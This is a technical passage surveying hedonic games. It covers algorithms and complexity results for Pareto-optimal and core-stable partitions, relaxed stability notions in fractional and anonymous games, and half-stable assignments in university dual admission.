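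The algorithm repeatedly looks for a perfect partition, one in which every player has a coalition he ranks at the top. At first it treats each player as indifferent between all his acceptable coalitions, so leaving everyone alone is perfect. It then makes one player at a time more demanding and keeps the change if a perfect partition still exists. Otherwise it rejects the change and does not try anything stricter for that player. When no player can demand more, any perfect partition for the current demands is Pareto optimal, meaning that no player's coalition can be improved without hurting someone else.

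For example, suppose three players have these preferences:

- Player 1 likes all company equally, and prefers it to being alone.
- Player 2 likes 12 best, and is indifferent between 23, 123 and being alone.
- Player 3 likes 23 best, then being alone, and rejects any coalition with player 1.

If player 3 first insists on coalition 23, the partition {1, 23} is perfect, because players 1 and 2 still accept any coalition that is no worse for them than being alone. If player 1 then insists on not being alone, or player 2 insists on 12, no perfect partition exists, so the algorithm rejects both demands and outputs {1, 23}. If player 1 had gone first, the algorithm would have output {12, 3}, which is also Pareto optimal.

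A player may distinguish up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ levels of preference, but the algorithm can find how much he can demand by binary search. With 30 players, this takes about 30 tests per player instead of half a billion. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time if we can compute both the relaxed preferences and a perfect partition for them in polynomial time. These conditions hold for the roommates problem and for players who judge a coalition by its worst member. With anonymous preferences or lists of acceptable coalitions, even finding a perfect partition is NP-hard.

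*Pareto-Optimality in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Bullinger, 2020) shows that in additively separable games, a perfect partition is easy to find if one exists. The obstacle is that once the algorithm treats several preference levels as equal, the relaxed preferences may no longer be expressible as sums of values for individual players. The paper also proves that finding a Pareto optimal partition in which nobody would rather be alone is NP-hard, even with symmetric values.

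The reduction is from exact cover. Each triple has a player who gets 2 from each of its three elements and 3 from each of two companions, so he can get his maximum of 6 from either the elements or the companions. Two more players ensure that the companions get their maximum either way. Each element gets at most 2, so everyone can reach their maximum exactly when an exact cover exists. If one exists, every Pareto optimal partition in which nobody would rather be alone gives all players their maximum.

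Total utility is a potential here too, since it rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. But when many players can change coalition at once, finding even one improving step is NP-hard. Without the requirement that nobody would rather be alone, Bullinger found a polynomial-time algorithm for symmetric games. One player forms a coalition with all his friends, and each of them in turn adds players he likes, provided all earlier members are indifferent to them. The remaining players then do the same.

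### Stars in fractional hedonic games

For the core, a potential must account for moves by whole groups. Such a potential exists for some fractional hedonic games. In these games, a player's utility is the average value he assigns to the members of his coalition, including a value of 0 for himself. *Fractional Hedonic Games* (Aziz, Brandl and colleagues, 2017) mainly studies the case where friendship is mutual, a friend is worth 1 and everyone else 0. A player then wants friends to make up as large a share of his coalition as possible.

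For example, suppose six players form two triangles of friends, and each player also has one friend in the other triangle. Each player has utility 3/6 in the coalition of all six but 2/3 in their own triangle, so each triangle blocks the coalition of six. With additive values, everyone would prefer the coalition of six because each would have three friends instead of two.

Deciding whether these games have a core stable partition is Sigma-2-p-hard. Aziz and colleagues constructed a game with 40 players and an empty core, but such examples may be rare when values vary more. They also report that Weese and colleagues sampled 10 million symmetric fractional games and found a core stable partition in every one. Weese and colleagues also applied a simple improvement method to data on Japanese municipal mergers. The method uses a solver to find a blocking coalition, forms it, and repeats. It always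 found a core stable partition, typically within a few hours, even with about 1,000 players, but it is not guaranteed to stop in every game.

A guarantee is possible if the friendship graph has no cycles of three or four players. The algorithm of Aziz and colleagues divides the players into stars, each consisting of a centre and one or more of his friends, called leaves. In a star with k members, the centre has utility (k − 1)/k and each leaf has 1/k. In a pair, both players have ½ and count as centres. The algorithm starts with any division into stars that leaves only friendless players alone, and repeats two kinds of step until neither is possible:

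- If two leaves of different stars are friends, they leave and form a pair.
- If a leaf is friends with the centre of another star that has at least two fewer members than his own, he moves there.

In an example with eight players, player 1 is friends with 2, 3, 4 and 5, and player 6 is friends with 7 and 8. Players 5 and 7 are also friends, as are 4 and 6. The only cycle, 1–4–6–7–5, has five players.

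| Step | Partition | Sum of squared sizes |
|---|---|---|
| start | {12345, 678} | 25 + 9 = 34 |
| 5 and 7 form a pair | {1234, 68, 57} | 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 |
| 4 moves to 6 | {123, 468, 57} | 9 + 9 + 4 = 22 |

The last step reduces player 8's utility from 1/2 to 1/3, so not everyone affected would accept it. Each step of the algorithm only has to bring the partition closer to one that no coalition blocks.

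The sum of the squared sizes measures this progress. When a leaf moves from a star with s members to one with t, and s is at least t + 2, the sum falls by 2(s − t) − 2, which is at least 2. When leaves of stars with s and t members form a pair, it falls by 2(s + t) − 6, which is at least 6. The sum starts at no more than n², so there are at most n²/2 steps. (Aziz and colleagues use a different potential and give a bound of n² steps, but their potential stays the same when a leaf moves from a star of four to a pair, as in the example.)

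Suppose a coalition S blocks the final partition. Nobody in S is friendless, because such a player could not gain. The number of centres in S then gives three cases:

- **No centres:** No two leaves are friends, so everyone in S has utility 0 and nobody gains.
- **One centre:** S is a star around this centre. He gains only if S is larger than his present star, and the leaves gain only if S is smaller than theirs. Their stars therefore have at least two more members than his, so a leaf could still have moved to him.
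- **Two or more centres:** Each centre already has at least ½, so more than half of S must be his friends. Any two centres in S then have enough friends in common to create a cycle of three or four players, which the graph does not contain.

When friendships can form cycles of four, some games have no core stable division into stars. One example has four bakers and ten millers, where every baker is friends with every miller and there are no other friendships. The coalition of all 14 is core stable, because in any other coalition either the bakers or the millers make up at least as large a share as they do in the full group, so the members of that side do not gain. Aziz and colleagues left open whether a core stable partition always exists when the players form two sides with friendships only between them. One does exist if everyone can be paired with a friend, because each player then has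 a value of ½, and in any coalition the members of the larger side have at most ½.

### Additively separable games compared

The table shows whether a stable partition always exists in additively separable games. Where one always exists, the table also shows how hard it is to find one. Otherwise, it shows how hard it is to decide whether a given game has one.

| Stability notion | Any values | Symmetric values |
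|---|---|---|
| Core | may not exist, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide | may not exist, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide |
| Strict core | may not exist, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide | may not exist, Sigma-2-p-complete to decide |
| Nash | may not exist, NP-complete to decide | always exists, PLS-complete to find |
| Individual | may not exist, NP-complete to decide | always exists, PLS-complete to find |
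| Only the coalition left can veto | may not exist, NP-complete to decide | always exists, polynomial to find |
| Contractual individual | always exists, polynomial to find | always exists, polynomial to find |

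## Weaker versions of the core that can be computed

Some blocking coalitions are unlikely to form. A group of 500 players is hard to organise, and few players would change groups for a gain of 1%. If we ignore such coalitions, a stable partition may exist even when the core is empty, and it may be easier to find.

### Limits on size and on gains

Fanelli, Monaco and Moscardelli define two weaker versions of the core in *Relaxed Core Stability in Fractional Hedonic Games*. A partition is in the q-size core if no coalition of at most q players blocks it. It is in the k-improvement core if no coalition would give every member more than k times their present utility. The q-size core is the ordinary core when q is the total number of players, and the k-improvement core is the ordinary core when k = 1.

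In fractional hedonic games, players care about the average value of their coalition. When values are symmetric and never negative, an algorithm can repeatedly pair the two remaining players with the highest value for each other. If the first pair has value v, each of the two gets v/2. With n players, no coalition can give either of them more than v(n − 1)/n, which is 2(1 − 1/n) times as much. The same argument applies to each later pair among the players who remain. The algorithm therefore finds a partition in the k-improvement core for k = 2(1 − 1/n) in polynomial time. The partition is also in the 2-size core, because for any two players from different pairs, the one paired first values their partner at least as much as the other player.

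The players may still have good reasons to leave their coalitions. If 30 players all value one another at 1, the algorithm puts them in 15 pairs, where each player gets utility 1/2. The coalition of all 30 would give each player 29/30, almost twice as much.

For k ≥ 2, players can also reach the k-improvement core by themselves. Suppose the members of a new coalition had a total utility of W before they left, and each more than doubles their utility by moving. Together they gain more than W. The players they leave behind lose at most W, because values are symmetric and their remaining companions count for more in a smaller coalition. Total utility therefore rises with every such move, so the moves must end. Fanelli and colleagues could not show that the moves end after polynomially many steps.

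They obtained stronger results for simple games, in which friendship is mutual, a friend is worth 1 and everyone else 0. If blocking coalitions of up to three players keep forming, the process ends after polynomially many steps. Each new coalition is one of the following:

- a triangle of friends, where everyone gets 2/3,
- a path, where the player in the middle gets 2/3 and the other two get 1/3, or
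- a pair of friends, who get 1/2 each.

To measure progress, Fanelli and colleagues count the triangles, then the pairs and paths together, then the paths alone. At each step, the first of these numbers to change goes up. Nobody leaves a triangle, because its members each get 2/3, the most anyone can get in a coalition of up to three players. For example, if players 1 to 4 stand in a row where only neighbours are friends, and the partition is {123, 4}, player 3 gets only 1/3 and leaves to join player 4. This gives {12, 34} and raises the number of pairs and paths from one to two. The process takes fewer than n³ steps, because the three numbers have fewer than n³ possible combinations. The final partition is in the 3-size core, and Fanelli and colleagues proved that it is also in the 3/2-improvement core.

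These guarantees cannot extend to the ordinary core. In the 40-player simple game with an empty core, every partition has a blocking coalition of at most 11 players. The largest q for which every simple game has a partition in the q-size core is therefore between 3 and 10, and Fanelli and colleagues left its exact value open. In the same 40-player game, every partition also has a coalition that would raise each member's utility by more than 1%.

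### How much larger coalitions can gain

A partition in the q-size core may still have larger blocking coalitions. Demeulemeester and Peters (2024), in *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games*, proved a limit on what their members can gain. In a symmetric fractional game, every coalition of m > q players has a member whose utility would rise by a factor of at most

1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋ / m,

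where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. For q = 3 and m = 4, this is 1 + 1/4 = 5/4.

A game with eight players reaches this limit. Four of them sit at a round table, where neighbours have value 2 for each other and players opposite each other have value 1. Each of the four also has a partner away from the table, with value 2, and all other values are 0. When everyone is paired with their partner, each player has utility 1. The partners cannot do better, so only players at the table could block. Two of them would get at most 1 each. In a group of three, the two who sit opposite each other would not gain, because they would each get (2 + 1)/3 = 1. But all four together would each get (2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5/4.

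To see why four players can never all do better than this, let u(i) be player i's present utility and v(i, j) the value that i and j have for each other. Among the four, choose the pair i and j with the largest value of

v(i, j) − 3u(i) − 3u(j),

and call the other two players x and y.

Player x cannot gain from a coalition with i and j. Suppose he could, so that v(x, i) + v(x, j) > 3u(x). Since no three players block, i or j would not gain. If it is i, then v(i, j) + v(i, x) ≤ 3u(i). Replacing i with x in the chosen pair would then change the expression above by

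v(x, j) − 3u(x) − v(i, j) + 3u(i) ≥ v(x, j) + v(i, x) − 3u(x) > 0,

which contradicts the choice of i and j. The same argument works for j, and for y in place of x.

Players x and y do not block as a pair either, so one of them, say x, has v(x, y) ≤ 2u(x). His values for the other three players add up to at most 3u(x) + 2u(x) = 5u(x), so the coalition of four gives him at most 5/4 of his current utility. The general proof uses groups of q − 1 players instead of the pair i and j.

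A larger coalition does not always allow a larger gain. For q = 3, the limit is 5/4 for four players, 6/5 for five and 4/3 for six. Suppose everyone's present utility is 1 and all values within the new coalition are 1 or 2. No three players can all have value 2 for one another, because each would get 4/3 and they would block. In a group of four, everyone can still have value 2 with two others, which gives each player (2 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5/4. A group of five can contain at most six such pairs, so someone has value 2 with only two others and gets (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/5 = 6/5.

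The limit is always below q/(q − 1), which settles two conjectures of Fanelli and colleagues about fractional games:

- Every partition in the q-size core is also in the q/(q − 1)-improvement core.
- The highest possible total utility is at most 2q/(q − 1) times the total in any partition in the q-size core, and no smaller factor works for all games.

The second result follows from the first, because Fanelli and colleagues showed that every partition in the k-improvement core has at least 1/(2k) of the maximum total. For q = 3, the total is at least a third of the maximum. Neither result guarantees that the q-size core is non-empty.

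Demeulemeester and Peters found the formula with the help of an integer program that searched for games with large gains. They proved that the limit is exact for q up to 4 and in some other cases. The smallest case they left open is q = 5 and m = 10, where the true limit is between 1.156 and 1.2.

The same method also covers other ways of adjusting for coalition size. In additively separable games with symmetric values, the factor is 1 + ⌊(m − 2)/(q − 1)⌋, which grows without bound in m. Even if no group of up to three players blocks, a coalition of 30 might increase everyone's utility 15-fold. In modified fractional games, where players average over their companions without counting themselves, the factor is 1, so any partition that no coalition of one or two players blocks is core stable. The pairing algorithm finds such a partition.

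These limits require symmetric valuations. Suppose three players each have utility 1 in the current partition and, going around in a cycle, each values the next player at M and the previous one at 0. No pair blocks, because one of its members would get 0. But all three together would get M/3 each, which can be arbitrarily large.

### Allowing a small fraction of coalitions to block

*ε-fractional core stability in Hedonic Games* (Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues, 2023) limits the number of blocking coalitions instead. A partition is ε-fractional core stable if less than a fraction ε of all coalitions block it.

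A random coalition contains each player with probability 1/2, so it usually has about n/2 members. The probability that it contains none of g particular players is only 2⁻ᵍ. The algorithms of Fioravanti and colleagues therefore make a few players so well off that they would refuse to join almost any coalition of about n/2 players. Nearly every coalition contains at least one of these players and so does not block.

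For simple fractional games, where friendship need not be mutual, the algorithm handles two cases. If enough players have a limited number of friends, it chooses some with the fewest. A player with d friends among n players would get about d/n in a random coalition. The algorithm usually gives each chosen player more than this by putting them in a small coalition with 2d/(n − d) of their friends, rounded up. For example, a player with 600 friends among 1,000 players gets 3/4 in a coalition with three of those friends, compared with about 0.6 in a random coalition.

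If almost everyone likes nearly all the others, these coalitions would have to be too large, so the algorithm chooses a player with the most friends, removes everyone that player does not like, and repeats with the remaining players. At least three quarters of the players remain at the end and form one coalition. The chosen players like everyone in it, so they could gain only in a larger coalition, and random coalitions are rarely that large.

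In both cases, the number of chosen players is about n^(1/3)/124, and the proof gives

ε = 2^(1 − n^(1/3)/124).

This approaches 0 as n grows, but very slowly. It is below 1 only with more than 124³ players, or about 1.9 million. With a billion players, it is about 0.75%.

In anonymous games, the algorithm considers only coalition sizes close to n/2, since almost all random coalitions have such a size. There are far fewer of these sizes than players, so many players must share a favorite among them. The algorithm forms as many coalitions of a popular size as it can, giving priority to the players who like that size best. For a million players, the guaranteed ε is about 5 in a million.

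The guarantee is much stronger if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the sizes can be ordered so that each player likes a size less the further it is from his favourite in either direction. The algorithm then chooses a median size, with at most half the players' favourites on each side of it. Players who prefer sizes in opposite directions from the chosen one cannot both gain from the same new coalition. If the coalitions of the chosen size contain enough players from both sides, every blocking coalition must leave out at least a quarter of all players. This gives ε = 4/2^(n/4), or about 1 in 8 million for 100 players. Fioravanti and colleagues give priority only to players whose favourite is the chosen size, but their count also requires the remaining places to be divided between the two sides.

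With 100 players there are about 10³⁰ coalitions, so even 1 in 8 million of them is about 10²³. These may include the coalitions that are easiest to organise. Only 166,750 coalitions have three or fewer members, so all of them could block without noticeably changing the fraction. Unlike a limit on coalition size, this measure counts large coalitions, but it gives almost no weight to small ones. Fioravanti and colleagues note that their algorithm for anonymous games may even leave players worse off than they would be alone.

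### Learning preferences from samples

The same algorithms can work without knowing the preferences in advance, if they can observe random coalitions and how much each member values them. In simple fractional games, each observation shows how many friends a player has in one coalition. This gives a linear equation, and enough equations reveal who his friends are. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

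16 ln(n/δ) + 4n

coalitions, or 522 for 100 players and δ = 0.05.

Anonymous games need more samples, because each observed coalition shows only how its members value one size. The algorithm has to learn every player's value for every size near n/2. The sufficient number of samples is proportional to n² ln(n²/δ)/ε, and is about 49 million for 100 players, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. If ε has to shrink exponentially with n, this number grows exponentially, so the strongest guarantee for single-peaked preferences can be achieved in polynomial time only if the preferences are already known.

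For anonymous games, similar guarantees hold even if some coalitions are more likely than others, as long as none is more than λ times as likely as another, for any fixed λ. Fioravanti and colleagues left open whether this extends to simple fractional games.

If the probabilities are unrestricted, ε cannot always be made small. Take a seven-player anonymous game with an empty core and add any number of players who always prefer larger coalitions. The original seven would rather be alone than in a coalition of more than seven. Suppose the only possible samples are the 127 coalitions of original players and the coalition of all the new players, each with probability 1/128. If the new players do not form one coalition by themselves, either that coalition blocks the partition or one of the original players blocks it alone. If they do, some coalition of original players blocks it, because the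 original game has an empty core. Every partition therefore has a blocking probability of at least 1/128, however many players there are. Applying the same method to the 40-player game gives a minimum of about 2⁻⁴⁰ for simple fractional games.

On a tree, by contrast, the sampling version of Demange's algorithm works for any probabilities.

### Half-stability in university admissions

In University Dual Admission, a student needs a place from both a programme and its university. A stable assignment always exists, but Csáji's reduction from Pure-Circuit shows that finding one is PPAD-complete. Biró and colleagues give an example in which letting students propose in order of preference fails. University U has two places and offers programmes A, B and C. University V has one place and offers programme D. Each programme has one place.

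| Student | Programmes, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | B |
| 3 | A, D |
| 4 | D, C |

Programme A prefers student 1 to student 3, while university U ranks the students 4, 3, 2, 1. Programme D and university V both prefer student 3 to student 4.

Suppose the students propose in the order 3, 4, 1, 2. Programme A first accepts student 3 but then drops him for student 1. Student 3 goes to D and displaces student 4, who goes to C. University U is now over its limit and turns away student 1. This leaves A empty, and student 3 wants to return. University U would accept him in place of student 2, so the assignment is unstable. But if the students propose again in the same order, they end up with the same assignment, so the process never stops.

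The problem arises when A gives up student 3 for someone the university later rejects. Half-stability accounts for such disagreements between a programme and the university. If a programme is full, a student's objection counts only if the programme and the university both prefer him to the same student already in the programme. If the programme has a free place, the usual definition of stability applies.

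To find a half-stable assignment, the algorithm replaces each programme's ranking of students with its university's ranking. This turns the problem into student-project allocation, which an algorithm by Abraham, Irving and Manlove solves in time proportional to the number of acceptable applications. In the solution, if a student would prefer another programme, either that programme's university is full of students it prefers to him, or the programme itself is full of such students. In the second case, the programme and the university cannot agree on anyone to replace, so his objection does not count.

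In the example, programme A now uses the university's ranking and keeps student 3. Student 2 gets B, student 4 gets D, and student 1 gets nothing. This assignment is also fully stable, because university U is full and ranks student 1 last.

The result is not always stable. Suppose a university has two places but only one programme, which has a single place. Two students apply, and the programme and the university disagree about which is better. The algorithm gives the place to the student the university prefers. This assignment is half-stable but not stable, because the programme would rather have the other student and the university has a free place. The algorithm does not use the programmes' rankings, so programmes are the ones that lose out under this weaker notion. If each university has only one place, however, the university and the programme can only replace the same student, so every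 half-stable assignment is stable.

### Which relaxations help

Half-stability makes the search easier in games where a core stable partition always exists. In fractional and anonymous games, the core can be empty, so a weaker notion must also guarantee that a solution exists. Limiting blocking coalitions to three players does not guarantee this in additively separable games, even with symmetric values. A solution that is guaranteed to exist can still be hard to find. For example, a stable matching with couples always exists if hospitals may slightly adjust their capacities, but finding one is still PPAD-hard.

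In the table, c is a positive constant that depends on the kind of game.

| Requirement | Games | Always possible? | Finding a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking coalition of up to 2 players | symmetric fractional | yes | polynomial |
| No blocking coalition of up to 3 players | simple fractional, mutual friendship | yes | polynomial |
| No blocking coalition of up to q players, q from 4 to 10 | simple fractional, mutual friendship | left open | left open |
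| No blocking coalition of up to q players, q ≥ 11 | simple fractional, mutual friendship | no | |
| No coalition improves all members by a factor above 2(1 − 1/n) | symmetric fractional, no negative values | yes | polynomial |
| No coalition improves all members by a factor above 3/2 | simple fractional, mutual friendship | yes | polynomial |
| Blocking fraction below about 2^(−cn^(1/3)) | simple fractional, anonymous | yes | polynomial |
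| Blocking probability below 1/128 for any sampling probabilities | anonymous | no | |
| Half-stability | University Dual Admission | yes | linear |
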